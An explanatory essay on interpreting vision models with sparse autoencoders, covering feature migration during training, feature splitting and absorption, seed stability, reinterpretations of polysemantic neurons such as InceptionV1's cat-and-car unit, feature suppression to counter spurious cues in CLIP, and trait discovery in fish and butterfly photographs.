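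In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) studied how features change while a model learns. They trained a small vision transformer for 300 epochs (passes through the data) to classify ImageNet photographs. They then trained a separate 960-feature autoencoder on the CLS token at each layer for many saved versions of the model.

The researchers tracked each feature by comparing how it ranked a set of test images with the rankings produced at other layers and epochs. To get a ranking at another layer or epoch, they either applied the original autoencoder to the vectors from there or found the most similar feature in the autoencoder trained there, whichever gave the higher correlation. They counted a feature as moving if the layer where it was easiest to detect shifted by more than one.

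Features moved towards earlier layers much more often than towards later ones, mostly in the first part of training. Where the movement was strongest, they shifted about 2.5 layers earlier on average. At any layer and epoch, at most 4% of features moved to later layers. Features in late layers settled first and most firmly. Those in early layers were more likely to keep moving or to spread across several layers, though some lasted through much of training.

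The features also became more specific to single ImageNet classes. Järve and colleagues called a feature class-specific if it responded to every other class less than half as strongly as to its top class. The table gives their counts for active features.

| Epoch | Active features | Class-specific | Share | Specific to a few related classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 825 | 70 | 8% | 0 |
| 100 | 959 | 259 | 27% | 22 |
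| 200 | 1,308 | 401 | 31% | 35 |
| 300 | 1,406 | 461 | 33% | 42 |

Most of the rise in the share happened by epoch 100. Like low label entropy, this measure doesn't distinguish a category from a look that only one class has. The model was also trained to separate the labelled classes, so CLIP and DINO may develop differently. Järve and colleagues found no clear relation between how class-specific a feature was and whether it moved.

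A feature can seem to disappear when it moves between layers during training. If a tomato feature is easiest to detect in layer 9 early in training and in layer 7 later, a researcher who looks only at layer 9 might conclude that the model has lost it.

### How a larger dictionary splits the tomato feature

Suppose a model represents every tomato as the sum of a "tomato" direction and a direction for its form (ripe, sliced or sauce), where all four directions are perpendicular unit vectors. A dictionary with room for only one tomato feature learns roughly the average of the three kinds of tomato, which lies mostly along the "tomato" direction. That feature responds to all three kinds, so it looks like a category feature.

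A larger dictionary could learn all four directions, one for "tomato" and one for each of the three forms, and rebuild each tomato from two features. It could instead learn three features, each halfway between "tomato" and one of the forms, and rebuild each tomato from one. Both options rebuild the vectors perfectly, but the sparsity penalty favours the second, just as it can favour a merged "red tomato" feature. The dictionary then has separate features for ripe tomatoes, sliced tomatoes and sauce, but no general tomato feature.

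The model is the same in both cases. A researcher who tested only the ripe-tomato feature would find a conjunction feature, and might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't connect ripe tomatoes with sliced ones. Testing the three features as a group would avoid this mistake.

A dictionary can also keep a general feature that fails to activate on some of the cases it should cover, a problem called absorption. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports this in a standard autoencoder trained on artificial data, where specific features always appeared together with a general one. The autoencoder's general feature did not activate when a specific one did. A tomato feature with this problem might respond to green and yellow tomatoes but not to ripe red ones, because a separate feature covers those. In the two-by-two test, making a tomato red would reduce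 the tomato feature's activation.

*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reports feature splitting in CLIP using ConSDL, a method that has no encoder and instead searches for the best set of activations for each vector. A "Golden Retriever" feature in a dictionary of 3,072 matched six features in a dictionary of 12,288, which responded to things such as fur, tails, muzzle shapes and puppies. For any two of the six, between 32% and 50% of the images that activated either one activated both. Several of the six seem to track appearance or body parts, so a feature that seems to track a category in a smaller dictionary can split into appearance features in a larger one.

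Standard and top-k autoencoders kept almost the same retriever feature at both sizes, with similarities of 0.99 and 0.98 between the decoder directions, so a larger dictionary can split a feature but doesn't always do so. The larger dictionaries also had about 128 active features per vector instead of 32, so size wasn't the only change. In a second example, size and sparsity were roughly constant, and the difference came from the training method. A standard autoencoder had one broad "beer bottle" feature, while ConSDL had five similar ones, including features for bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses.

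Another possible cause is that standard autoencoders process each patch separately, although neighbouring patches often show the same object. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* that this breaks up visual concepts. Their alternative, which takes neighbouring patches into account, made DINOv2's features more interpretable but reconstructed fine spatial detail less accurately.

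### Keeping broad and narrow features together

A hierarchical, or Matryoshka, autoencoder trains several nested dictionaries at once. Its reconstruction loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_{1:m} \rVert_2^2$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_{1:m}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ features only, and the sum covers a few values of $m$. The smallest group has to rebuild every vector without help from the others. If it includes a general tomato feature, that feature has to stay active for ripe tomatoes too, or the smallest group's reconstruction gets worse. Later groups can add features for ripe, sliced and cooked tomatoes.

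*Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies this design to CLIP. *CFM* (2026) uses it on CLIP patch vectors, with 8,192 features in six groups of about 65 to 4,450 features each. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, the resulting hierarchy matched the biological classification of species well. But related species often look alike, so a hierarchy based on appearance could match it too.

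The smallest group learns whatever broad features reduce the error most, and these need not be categories. One could be "tomato", with ripe and green tomatoes below it, or "red and round", with tomatoes, cherries and balls below it. Hierarchy may also make single features less useful for recognising a class. When Choi and colleagues used only the best CLIP feature for each class in six image collections, the hierarchical autoencoder had an average precision of 0.42, compared with 0.48 for the standard one.

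### Retraining with another random seed

A random seed determines the numbers that training starts from. To compare dictionaries trained from two seeds, researchers pair their features one-to-one so that the decoder directions are as similar as possible overall. Stability is the average similarity of the pairs, and it is 1 if the directions in every pair are identical.

*Archetypal SAE* (2025) reports a stability of about 0.5 for top-k autoencoders on DINOv2 when only the seed changed. Papadimitriou and colleagues found a stability of 0.16 for SigLIP 2 dictionaries with 4,096 features, but 0.92 for the 512 features with the highest average activation, which account for about 99% of total activation. Common features included "red" and "two women", while rare ones included "yaks" and "Valentine's Day hearts".

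A tomato feature may be unstable in a dictionary trained on general photographs but stable in one trained on food photographs, where tomatoes are common. Keeping only the stable features could also give a biased picture of the model. Colours appear on many kinds of object, so this filter might remove more features for narrow categories than for colours.

The training method affects stability too. In CLIP dictionaries with 12,288 features, Choi and colleagues found that about 9,000 ConSDL features had an average similarity above 0.7 with their matches from two other seeds. A standard autoencoder had about 4,000. *Archetypal SAE* instead proposes restricting the directions a dictionary can learn, and reports much higher stability. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) objects that both training runs began from the same cluster centres. Their final agreement therefore doesn't show that the method would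 produce similar features from different starting points.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) notes that, in language models, automated methods can produce plausible explanations even for features that don't recur across seeds.

Features with similar directions don't necessarily have similar effects. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) removed a feature from a vision model, then separately removed its match from a dictionary trained with another seed. The match passed if its removal changed the model's output in nearly the same way, with a difference at most half the size of the first feature's effect. Li tested 2,560 pairs in each setting.

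| Vision model and layer | Features in the dictionary | Pairs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% |

None of the pairs passed when Li shuffled the matches, so chance doesn't explain these results. Feature splitting explains few of the failures. Li tried to reproduce each feature's effect with a weighted combination of all the features in the other dictionary. In the three main settings, which exclude the second row of the table, this worked for at most 11 of the hundreds of pairs whose encoder or decoder directions matched poorly.

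Li trained each autoencoder on only 4,000 photographs, and larger training sets might give more reproducible features. Li also hoped to test whether features that pass keep their names, but could name too few of them with the available object labels. It is still unknown whether category features recur more often than appearance features.

### Separating the model from the autoencoder

The contents of the vectors depend on the vision model, including its training objective, how long it trained and the layer. How the autoencoder divides those contents into features also depends on its size, penalty, structure, training images and seed. In Li's results, the gap between 41% and 70% for layer 11 of DINOv2 comes from the autoencoder, because only the dictionary's size changed. The gap between layers 6 and 11 may not come from depth alone, because the layer-6 autoencoders also used the most features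 per vector of the three main settings, 552 on average.

Järve and colleagues found that features from later layers had higher label entropy than those from earlier layers when the model and autoencoder used ImageNet, but lower entropy when they used a collection with ten broad categories. The researchers suggest that 960 features are too few to give each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes its own feature, but more than enough for ten categories. If so, the high entropy in later layers with ImageNet is partly due to the size of the dictionary.

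The difference between CLIP and DINOv2 could also come from their autoencoders, because each model had its own. To help separate the two causes, a researcher could train a linear classifier directly on each model's vectors to distinguish ripe tomatoes from other red, round things, then test it on green tomatoes and limes. If the classifier works on DINOv2's vectors but no single DINOv2 feature passes the same test, the vectors contain the information and the autoencoder has split it across features or left it out. If the classifier works only on CLIP's vectors, the difference probably comes from the models. Repeating the search for a tomato feature with several seeds and dictionary sizes would be a further check.

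## What the answer changes about naming and using features

Whether a feature counts as polysemantic depends on what we think it responds to. A feature that is active on tomatoes and red balls is polysemantic if it responds to kinds of object, since it mixes two categories, but monosemantic if it responds to anything red, glossy and round. Testing the feature on other objects can help show which interpretation is right.

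| What the feature responds to | Ripe tomato | Red ball | Glossy red doorknob | Green tomato | Blue ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One look: red, glossy and round | Strong | Strong | Strong | Weak | Weak |
| Two categories: tomatoes and balls | Strong | Strong | None | Strong | Strong |
| Two conjunctions: ripe tomatoes and red balls | Strong | Strong | None | None | None |

The doorknob is the most useful test because it has the look but belongs to neither category. Without it, a researcher can't tell whether a feature responds to the look on any object or only on objects in those two categories.

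### The neuron for cats and cars

Neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet), the best-known example of a polysemantic unit, responds to both cat faces and car fronts. The experiments described in *what are polysemantic neurons* ruled out the idea that it detects sleekness, but cats and cars could look alike in some other way.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that researchers had misread the classic examples of polysemantic neurons in image models. Cammarata, who works at the AI company Goodfire, co-wrote the paper that made one of these neurons famous. According to 高 (2026), in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, Cammarata now thinks that neuron detects V shapes. Pointed fox faces, flames and V-shaped jets of water from fireboats activate it, while round faces, balls and wheels suppress it.

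The flames and water jets are useful for the same reason as the doorknob. They are neither cats nor cars, so they are much better evidence for a V-shape detector than more pictures of cats would be. A round-faced cat would be another good test, since a neuron that detects V shapes should respond to it only weakly.

The earlier reading relied partly on images generated to activate the neuron as strongly as possible. ImageNet has many photographs of cats and dogs, and the generated images included whiskers and fur that weren't needed to activate the neuron. Cammarata's team generated images that activate the neuron more like real photographs do, and also looked at what suppressed it.

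Cammarata also reinterprets a case in which information about cars seemed to spread into a group of unrelated dog neurons. In Cammarata's account, those neurons detect things that face the camera and have matching left and right sides. If so, researchers had named the neurons after a category when the neurons tracked a pose.

Cammarata's explanation is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts by responding to one thing and gradually extends to related things. In one example, a neuron for rapeseed flowers extends to other yellow things, to round things, to dogs in flower fields and eventually to broccoli. Each step is reasonable, but a long enough chain can connect almost anything, so finding one afterwards is weak evidence for the explanation. The explanation is more convincing if it predicts which new images will activate the neuron.

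Cammarata tested a prediction of superposition by cutting a layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retraining the model. The ten neurons covered broader patterns instead of mixing unrelated things, and one replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles. But curves are common in photographs, and Elhage and colleagues found that small networks drop common properties instead of superposing them. Shrinking a late layer that represents many rare objects would be a harder test.

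Cammarata also reports that, with modern architectural changes and the same model size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret. But a neuron can be easy to interpret without being semantic. The neuron for V shapes, for example, would count as interpretable even though it tracks appearance.

### Whether to use autoencoders at all

If neurons are already interpretable, researchers could study them directly instead of training a sparse autoencoder. An autoencoder could also hide what the model is doing. If it replaced the V-shape neuron with a cat feature and a car feature, both names would seem reasonable, but neither would refer to the shape the model had detected.

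高 also reports that autoencoder features responded several times more broadly than the original neurons. This breadth is a fault only if the things a feature responds to have nothing in common. A feature for red, for example, should respond to more things than a neuron for tomatoes.

Other researchers were more cautious, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, one of the developers of Matryoshka autoencoders, said the work was interesting but didn't significantly change the big picture. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Cammarata accepts that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

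Most of the follow-up work concerns language models. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons can be as sparse a basis as autoencoder features. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that neurons added two unrelated concepts to the model's output at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. One neuron had seemingly unrelated inputs, a fact about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and a fact about who wrote the fourth Gospel, but it added the same name, "John", to complete both.

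A model may use many neurons at once, even if each one is easy to interpret. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons language models need to keep their predictions almost unchanged. The largest Gemma 3 model needed a smaller share of its neurons than the smallest (21.5% against 37.9%), but about twenty times as many neurons for each piece of text.

Cammarata's evidence on vision models comes from image classifiers such as InceptionV1 and ConvNeXt. It is a good reason to compare autoencoder features with neurons in CLIP and DINO, but not yet a reason to stop using autoencoder features in those models.

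### What a wrong name costs

Suppose a researcher wants a model to ignore tomatoes and suppresses a feature named "tomato" that actually encodes red gloss. The edit will also affect strawberries and red peppers, and it will miss green tomatoes. How much this matters depends on which of these objects the photographs contain. The table uses invented numbers and assumes the feature is active on all red, glossy objects and nothing else.

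| | Pizzas and salads | Greengrocers' shelves |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of ripe tomatoes | 100 | 100 |
| Photographs of green tomatoes | 2 | 40 |
| Photographs of strawberries or red peppers | 5 | 100 |
| Share of affected photographs that show tomatoes | 95% | 50% |
| Share of tomato photographs affected | 98% | 71% |

The wrong name does almost no harm in photographs of pizzas and salads, so a researcher who tested the edit only on those would probably trust it. But half of the photographs of greengrocers' shelves that the edit affects don't show tomatoes.

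The same mistake can lead to a wrong explanation. If the feature raises the score for caprese salad, the researcher might conclude that the model recognises the dish by its tomatoes. But the model might also label strawberries with mozzarella as caprese salad, and miss a caprese salad made with yellow tomatoes.

The opposite error also causes problems. Someone who wants a classifier to ignore colour might suppress a feature named "red" that actually tracks tomatoes. The classifier would get worse at recognising tomatoes and would still use colour to recognise strawberries. If the feature tracks pizza, suppressing it would damage pizza recognition but would not affect how the classifier processes a tomato on a plain background.

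### Suppressing hair colour, backgrounds and printed words

Researchers sometimes need an appearance or context feature. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, tried to stop CLIP from relying on three misleading cues: blond hair when it classifies faces as male or female, the background when it classifies birds as waterbirds or landbirds, and words written on a photograph.

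They chose features by comparing images with and without the cue. For feature $j$, let $\bar f_j^{\,+}$ be its average activation on images with the cue and $\bar f_j^{\,-}$ its average on images without it. They suppressed every feature for which

$$\bar f_j^{\,+} > \bar f_j^{\,-} + \tau$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold. For faces and birds, they set $\tau$ in two ways. The strict setting aimed to raise both overall accuracy and accuracy in the worst group, the combination of label and cue that CLIP handles worst. The relaxed setting put the worst group first and let accuracy in other groups fall by up to 4%. The table gives the worst group's accuracy at the best layer.

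| Task | No suppression | Strict | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, with hair colour suppressed | 77.78% | 81.11% | 86.67% |
| Birds, with background suppressed | 22.43% | 24.61% | 36.60% |

The improvement for faces is modest. The worst-group percentages are all consistent with a group of 180 photographs, which would mean the strict edit corrected six and the relaxed edit sixteen. Choosing the best layer and autoencoder also biases the result upward. But the effect is probably real, because the strict edit helped at every layer, while suppressing randomly chosen features at the same setting never changed the worst group's accuracy.

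The bird result is weaker. Random guessing between the two labels would be right half the time, and even the relaxed edit left accuracy well below that. Joseph and colleagues suggest that spread-out properties such as backgrounds are easier to isolate in early layers, before they mix with other features.

The selection method could be another reason. Features more active on photographs of blond people may respond to make-up or long hair, if those are more common among the blond people in the collection. Features more active on water backgrounds may likewise respond to ducks. Suppressing such features would remove information the classifier needs.

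For written words, Joseph and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing the same photographs before and after they added a misleading word, such as "tiger". Only the writing differed, so the subject of the photograph couldn't explain a difference in activation. They also included features with similar decoder directions, which brought the total to 495 of the dictionary's 49,152 features.

Suppressing these features raised accuracy from 66% to 72%, from 63% to 67% and from 54% to 79% on three collections of photographs with misleading words. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell by only 0.7 percentage points, which suggests that most of the suppressed features carried little information about the objects. Some CLIP features, however, respond both to a word and to pictures of what it means, as Lim and colleagues found with "cake". Suppressing the cake feature would stop the written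 word from misleading CLIP but also make real cakes harder to recognise.

The face experiment also bears on whether autoencoders are worth using. When Joseph and colleagues applied the strict procedure to CLIP's own units, the worst group's accuracy never rose above 78.89%, and the selected units had mixed top images. But these units seem to be entries in the vectors that pass between layers, and the neurons inside each layer's small network could do better. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion to Cammarata's essay, studies those neurons.

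### Fish anatomy and butterfly wings

Biologists often know an animal's species already and want to measure its visible traits. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (Beattie, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) tested whether autoencoder features could reveal such traits without anyone specifying them in advance.

Researchers trained autoencoders on DINOv3's patch vectors for 56,300 photographs of fish. They then used another 4,600 photographs, in which people had outlined ten body parts, to find the feature that best matched each part. The matches included features for the head, the dorsal fin and the eye.

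Average precision measures how well a feature ranks patches that show a part above patches that don't, and a perfect score is 1. The mean across the ten parts was 0.54, and seven parts had a feature that scored at least 0.3. Parts that covered more patches had better matches, so this method is least reliable for the rare traits that a biologist might most want to find.

A biologist measuring fins may not need to know whether a feature tracks the fin's appearance or the fin as a kind of body part, as long as it responds to fins across the species in the study. The difference could matter for eyes. A feature for dark, round spots would respond to the eyes of most fish, but also to the false eyespots that some butterflyfish have near their tails. A biologist who used it to measure eye size would get wrong results for those species.

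Beattie and colleagues also studied *Heliconius* butterflies, in which subspecies of two different species have evolved to look almost identical. They ranked features by how well their activations separated the two members of each lookalike pair:

$$\text{selectivity} = 2\left|\frac{U}{n_1 n_2} - 0.5\right|$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of photographs of the two subspecies. Of all possible pairs with one photograph from each subspecies, $U$ is the number in which the feature activates more strongly on the first subspecies. A feature that does so in 95% of pairs has a selectivity of 0.9.

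An expert examined the five highest-ranked features for each of three pairs of lookalike butterflies. Between 60% and 100% of these features matched traits that biologists use to tell the butterflies apart, such as the fringe of the hindwing and the position of a red patch on the forewing. One ranking also revealed a labeling error. The photograph labeled *Heliconius melpomene* that most strongly activated a feature for the shape of the hindwing's rays showed *Heliconius erato*.

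In this study, a category feature would be unhelpful because a feature that responded to *erato* as a species could have a selectivity of 1 without showing the biologist which marking to look at. The features that didn't match a known trait could be new discoveries, or they could reflect differences in how people photographed the specimens. Beattie and colleagues describe their results as rediscovery and leave the search for unknown traits to future work.

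### What a feature description should state

A one-word name can't record which explanations a researcher has tested. The table gives a fuller description of a tomato feature that turned out to track appearance. All the details in the table are invented.

| Part of the description | Example |
|---|---|
| Property | Red, glossy, rounded surfaces |
| Tests | Mean activation of 8.0 on ripe tomatoes, 6.5 on red balls, 2.0 on green tomatoes and 0.5 on grey balls, with 25 images of each |
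| Effect of suppression | Lowers the scores for ripe tomatoes and strawberries, but not for green tomatoes |
| Counterexamples | Inactive on glossy red cars; weakly active on orange peppers |
| Not tested | Matte red objects, drawings, written words |
| Source | CLIP base model, layer 11; autoencoder with 49,152 features, trained on ImageNet with seed 1; test photographs on plain backgrounds |

Counterexamples are as important as the tests. If the feature encoded red gloss in general, it should respond to glossy red cars. It doesn't, and recording this would let other researchers know that the stated property is incomplete, perhaps because the feature also depends on size or curvature.

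A feature's description should cover weak activations as well as strong ones. Cammarata mentions a language-model neuron for the *Titanic* that responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines. A tomato feature might similarly respond strongly to ripe tomatoes and weakly to anything red. Checking what pushes the feature's raw score below zero is also useful, since what suppressed the cat-and-car neuron helped to identify it.

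Automatic naming methods can only assign words from their vocabulary. Joseph and colleagues amplified features and recorded which of 5,000 words CLIP matched to the image. Amplifying one feature raised the scores for "sand", "desert", "beach", "ground" and "floor", but also for "ring", "mouse" and "shell". The researchers suspect that no word in the list fitted this feature. A pale, grainy look might explain most of these words, but naming the feature "sand" would hide that possibility.

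One way to test a description is to give it to someone who hasn't seen the feature's activations. DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026) reports such a test on 200 randomly chosen neurons in a language model. AI agents used written descriptions to produce new examples that should activate each neuron and similar examples that shouldn't. For the descriptions the researchers could evaluate, 76% of the examples meant to activate the neuron did so strongly, compared with 11% of the examples meant not to.

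Tests of a vision feature's description should use examples where appearance and category differ. For "tomato", these should include red balls and strawberries, which shouldn't activate the feature, and green tomatoes, which should. Without them, the test can't distinguish "tomato" from "red gloss", and neither can an automated interpretability score on ordinary photographs. Pictures from Reconstructive SAE Intervention can support a description if the edits changed the feature as intended.

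A researcher who has looked only at the images that activate a feature most strongly can still describe it accurately, for example as "active on ripe tomatoes in food photographs; appearance and category not separated". This is less convenient than "tomato", but the next user will know to test the feature on a green tomato and a red ball before suppressing it.
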